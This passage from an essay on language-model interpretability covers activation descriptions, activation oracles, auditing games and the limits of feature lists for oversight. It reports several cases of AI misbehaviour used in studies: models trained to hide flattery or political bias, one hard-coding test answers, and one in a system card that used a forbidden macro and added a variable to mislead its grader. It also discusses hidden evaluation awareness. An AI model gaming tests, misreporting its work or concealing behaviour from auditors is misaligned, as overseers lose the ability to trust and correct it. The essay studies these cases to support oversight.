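This measure does not require the text to be readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. They then checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in what the sentences mean, not in the particular marks.

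People can therefore learn something about what an activation represents even if it contains no symbols. The words in the description are symbols as much as any written words are, but the vector they describe may vary continuously. The second premise is still partly right, because a reader needs words like "evaluation" to mean the same thing in each description. But the network itself doesn't have to meet this requirement.

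The descriptions are often wrong in detail. One, for a text about Korean historical records, mentioned a chronicle that the text didn't. Claims were more often correct when they were general or when they recurred at several positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming anything important by other methods.

One way to confirm a description is to edit it and see whether the model's output changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The team rewrote the description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. With strong enough edits, the model ended the couplet on "mouse"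 or "house" about half the time.

The most useful application so far is to detect suspicions that a model doesn't express. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and could blackmail the engineer. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about being tested, but the descriptions of its activations included "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such signs in 16 evaluations. In ten of them, more than 5 percent of transcripts showed these signs, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions showed them, and both sessions were about designing evaluations.

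No one can check these findings against what the model believed. The signs became rarer when the team made the prompts more realistic, and more common when the team pushed the activations towards a direction associated with being tested. We would expect these changes if the signs tracked suspicion, but they don't establish how strongly the model suspected a test. Across the whole blackmail test, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than the model's own words did, partly because the team sampled only 50 positions in each long response.

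A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that oracles matched or beat the best methods that had no access to activations on two of three tasks in which a model was hiding a secret. But the way a question is asked can affect the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, rewording a question changed scores by up to 10 percent, and an oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian may just guess.

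### Propositions and new words

Some of what overseers want to know involves more than single units. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Overseers also need to know how the system relates to the proposition, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has war as its goal. Philosophers call states such as belief and desire propositional attitudes. Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a thought log, a record of the most relevant attitudes in an AI system over time.

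A perfect dictionary of concepts would therefore not be enough for this kind of oversight, and symbols might not be necessary for it. Chalmers counts states with map-like contents as attitudes, and even the simple goals of a thermostat, which has a target temperature but contains no sentence about it. He also allows for degrees of belief, so attitudes don't have to be on or off.

Chalmers takes his approach from a tradition called radical interpretation. The philosopher David Lewis asked how to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about them. Lewis's interpreter, like Haugeland's, has to make sense of a whole system at once.

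Thought logging is still mostly a proposal. Chalmers acknowledges that existing work pays little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge, although goals matter at least as much for safety. Even if a probe can detect from a network's activations whether a proposition is true, the network may not represent that proposition as a unit, since the probe may be combining information that the network never combines. McCoy and colleagues' edits are better evidence, because GPT-OSS used the arrangement of the parts to produce its answers. But those experiments concerned sentences and formulas in the input, not the model's goals.

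People can also learn new words for concepts that only machines have. Joshi and colleagues cite a study in which chess grandmasters improved by learning concepts that researchers had extracted from a chess program. Most of the second premise still holds, because a new word is useful only if the concept recurs and people can recognise it. A label therefore still needs a constant meaning, even if it doesn't have to be familiar.

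### What audits have found with imperfect units

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions two earlier games with human teams. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in how it was scored during training. In the other, prompting models and reading their answers was not enough to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

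People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. The agent could chat with each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its behaviour.

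By chatting alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, and had no access to activations. SAEs gave little benefit overall. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it and were trained less strongly to conceal it, five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained more strongly to conceal it, these tools made the agent perform slightly worse.

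SAEs did help in one case. Some models produced text sceptical of AI regulation when the topic was specific laws. On one of these models, the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts by chatting and eight times with an SAE, which showed it latents for AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with the best prompting tools.

In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers to the tests. The SAE gave the agent a readable, relevant unit, a latent for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and didn't form the right hypothesis.

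Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game about exploiting scoring errors, again with an AI auditor. The model had learned from invented documents that scoring systems share certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. With an SAE, the auditor found evidence of individual biases but not of the idea that connected them. The descriptions in ordinary language included that idea, and the auditor could use them to succeed without access to the training data. In earlier work, an auditor with an SAE had succeeded only if the SAE's training data included the invented documents.

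These games show that SAEs, the existing tool that looks most like a vocabulary, are not the best tool for this job. But SAE latents are not symbols in Haugeland's sense, so the games don't show that symbols would be useless to an auditor. The games are also unrealistic in a way that probably favours tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that training a model on a narrow quirk often leaves a concept in its activations that is nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for what doesn't belong. The causes of natural behaviour are usually in the prompt already.

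Developers have also used these tools on models they were about to release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompt. The team therefore looked for and found training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

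In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate analysis tracing the influence of SAE features supported this.

A more worrying example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable to its script indicating that it had not. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions suggested that the model meant the variable to mislead the grader, although it never wrote this. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the same report, lists SAE features with labels like "strategic manipulation"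 and "avoiding suspicion". These are reasons to investigate further, but they don't establish that the model was manipulating anyone, because labels can easily be wrong.

It is less clear whether the researchers needed these tools. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases, including the Russian answers and the rigged calculator, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. A guess still needs confirming, and in the Russian case the training data confirmed it. They also note that the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) mainly used interpretability for questions without a known answer, such as a model's unspoken suspicions of being tested. Most of the examples, they add, came with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

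### Knowledge that no unit stands for

The audits found particular problems, but a regulator might want to know that a network has no dangerous ones. Interpretability researchers have discussed checking this by listing all of a network's features and examining each one, a plan called enumerative safety. The plan relies on what its critics call the strong feature hypothesis, which is that a network's whole computation consists of operations on features, that every feature is a direction, and that people can understand the meaning of each feature by itself.

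Good evidence supports the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions. But the strong hypothesis doesn't follow from that claim, however many examples researchers collect, because a network may also do things for which it has no feature.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in the essay "Styles of Mental Representation" that a system can know something without any state that stands for it. Such tacit knowledge consists in how the system is disposed to behave. In Dennett's best-known example, the designer of a rival chess program complained that a program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This usefully described how the program played, but no line of its code was about bringing the queen out early.

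More generally, some knowledge must be tacit because a system has to know how to use its explicit representations. Suppose a chess player decides on a legal move by picturing the board. The player still has to decide which moves are legal in the picture, which is the same problem. A written rule about how knights move doesn't help unless the player knows how to apply it, and a second rule about applying the first would need a third. At some point the system must respond in the right way without consulting another rule. Similarly, a network can't understand dogs merely by activating a dog feature, because the rest of the network has to use that feature appropriately.

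This regress refutes the idea that a list of represented contents could include everything a system knows. It doesn't show that networks lack symbols, because Haugeland's formal systems avoid it too. A machine can cancel equal addends without consulting a statement of the rule. The regress is a serious problem for enumerative safety if a network represents some of its goals tacitly. An animal can act in ways that spread its genes without representing that aim, because many separate habits together have that effect. A language model might likewise pursue a goal through many small dispositions, each of which would look harmless on a list.

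The chess program AlphaZero is another example. It may choose one move over another because of what its search finds many moves ahead. Some state must record the choice, but the reasons for it may be spread over the whole search, with no state that represents them.

Whether the goals of language models are tacit in this way is an open question. Some tacit knowledge is easier to find than these examples suggest. Budding uses an account by the philosopher Martin Davies, on which a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it contains no written rule but has an internal structure that guides its behaviour as the rule would. Researchers can look for such structures and change them. In one experiment, researchers edited a model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin. The model then answered other questions accordingly, for instance by mentioning the Brandenburg Gate as a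 landmark on the way to the tower. In Dennett's cases, by contrast, there may be no separate structure to find or edit.

The strong feature hypothesis has fewer supporters than it had in 2024, and many researchers now use SAEs to explore networks without expecting to find the true variables. A partial list of features can still be useful for finding signs of danger, but it can't establish that there is no danger.

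### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has transparency rules for high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or credit decisions. Article 13 requires these systems to operate transparently enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

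None of these articles requires a network to have readable internal units. They concern what people need to understand about outputs and decisions, and don't specify how to reach that understanding. They would not require symbols even if, as one could argue, nobody can explain the main elements of a decision without knowing how the network reached it. An experiment like the one with the renamed parameters can identify a cause without anyone reading the activations.

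### Assuming, judging and requiring

Researchers can interpret networks without assuming that they contain symbols, for example with descriptions in ordinary language or probes for continuous quantities. Starting from that assumption can still be reasonable if the experiment could show it to be wrong. Hu and colleagues recommend treating any unit of explanation as a hypothesis in this way. Gupta and colleagues' study of the weekdays is a good example because it could have found a continuous circle instead of separate types.

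It is better to judge a method by whether its results predict what the model will do in new cases, survive interventions, and add anything to what one can learn from prompts. Requiring symbols from every method would be a mistake, because it would favor the less accurate method for a quantity that varies smoothly, such as a count of characters. Still, if the right description depends on its purpose, as Williams and colleagues argue, symbols will sometimes be the right standard. A reading that will shut a system down automatically should have no borderline cases, and a reading that people want to compare over several years should keep the same meaning.

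The case for requiring deployed networks to have symbols is the weakest. At present, such a rule would exclude the strongest models or make them far more expensive, and it wouldn't guarantee oversight even if developers could comply. A concept unit can carry information that its label doesn't cover, and a network could have a perfect symbol for deception and still deceive people without using it. A narrower rule makes more sense where a system has to record something definite, such as who approved a payment. The system can write the name in text, and ordinary software can check it against a list of people allowed to approve payments.

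For everything else, a regulator could ask for evidence instead of a particular kind of unit. A developer who relies on a reading of a model's activations would have to state what the reading is supposed to detect, which inputs and model versions researchers have tested it on, what happened when they intervened, and how often the reading was wrong. The developer would have to test it again after each further round of training.
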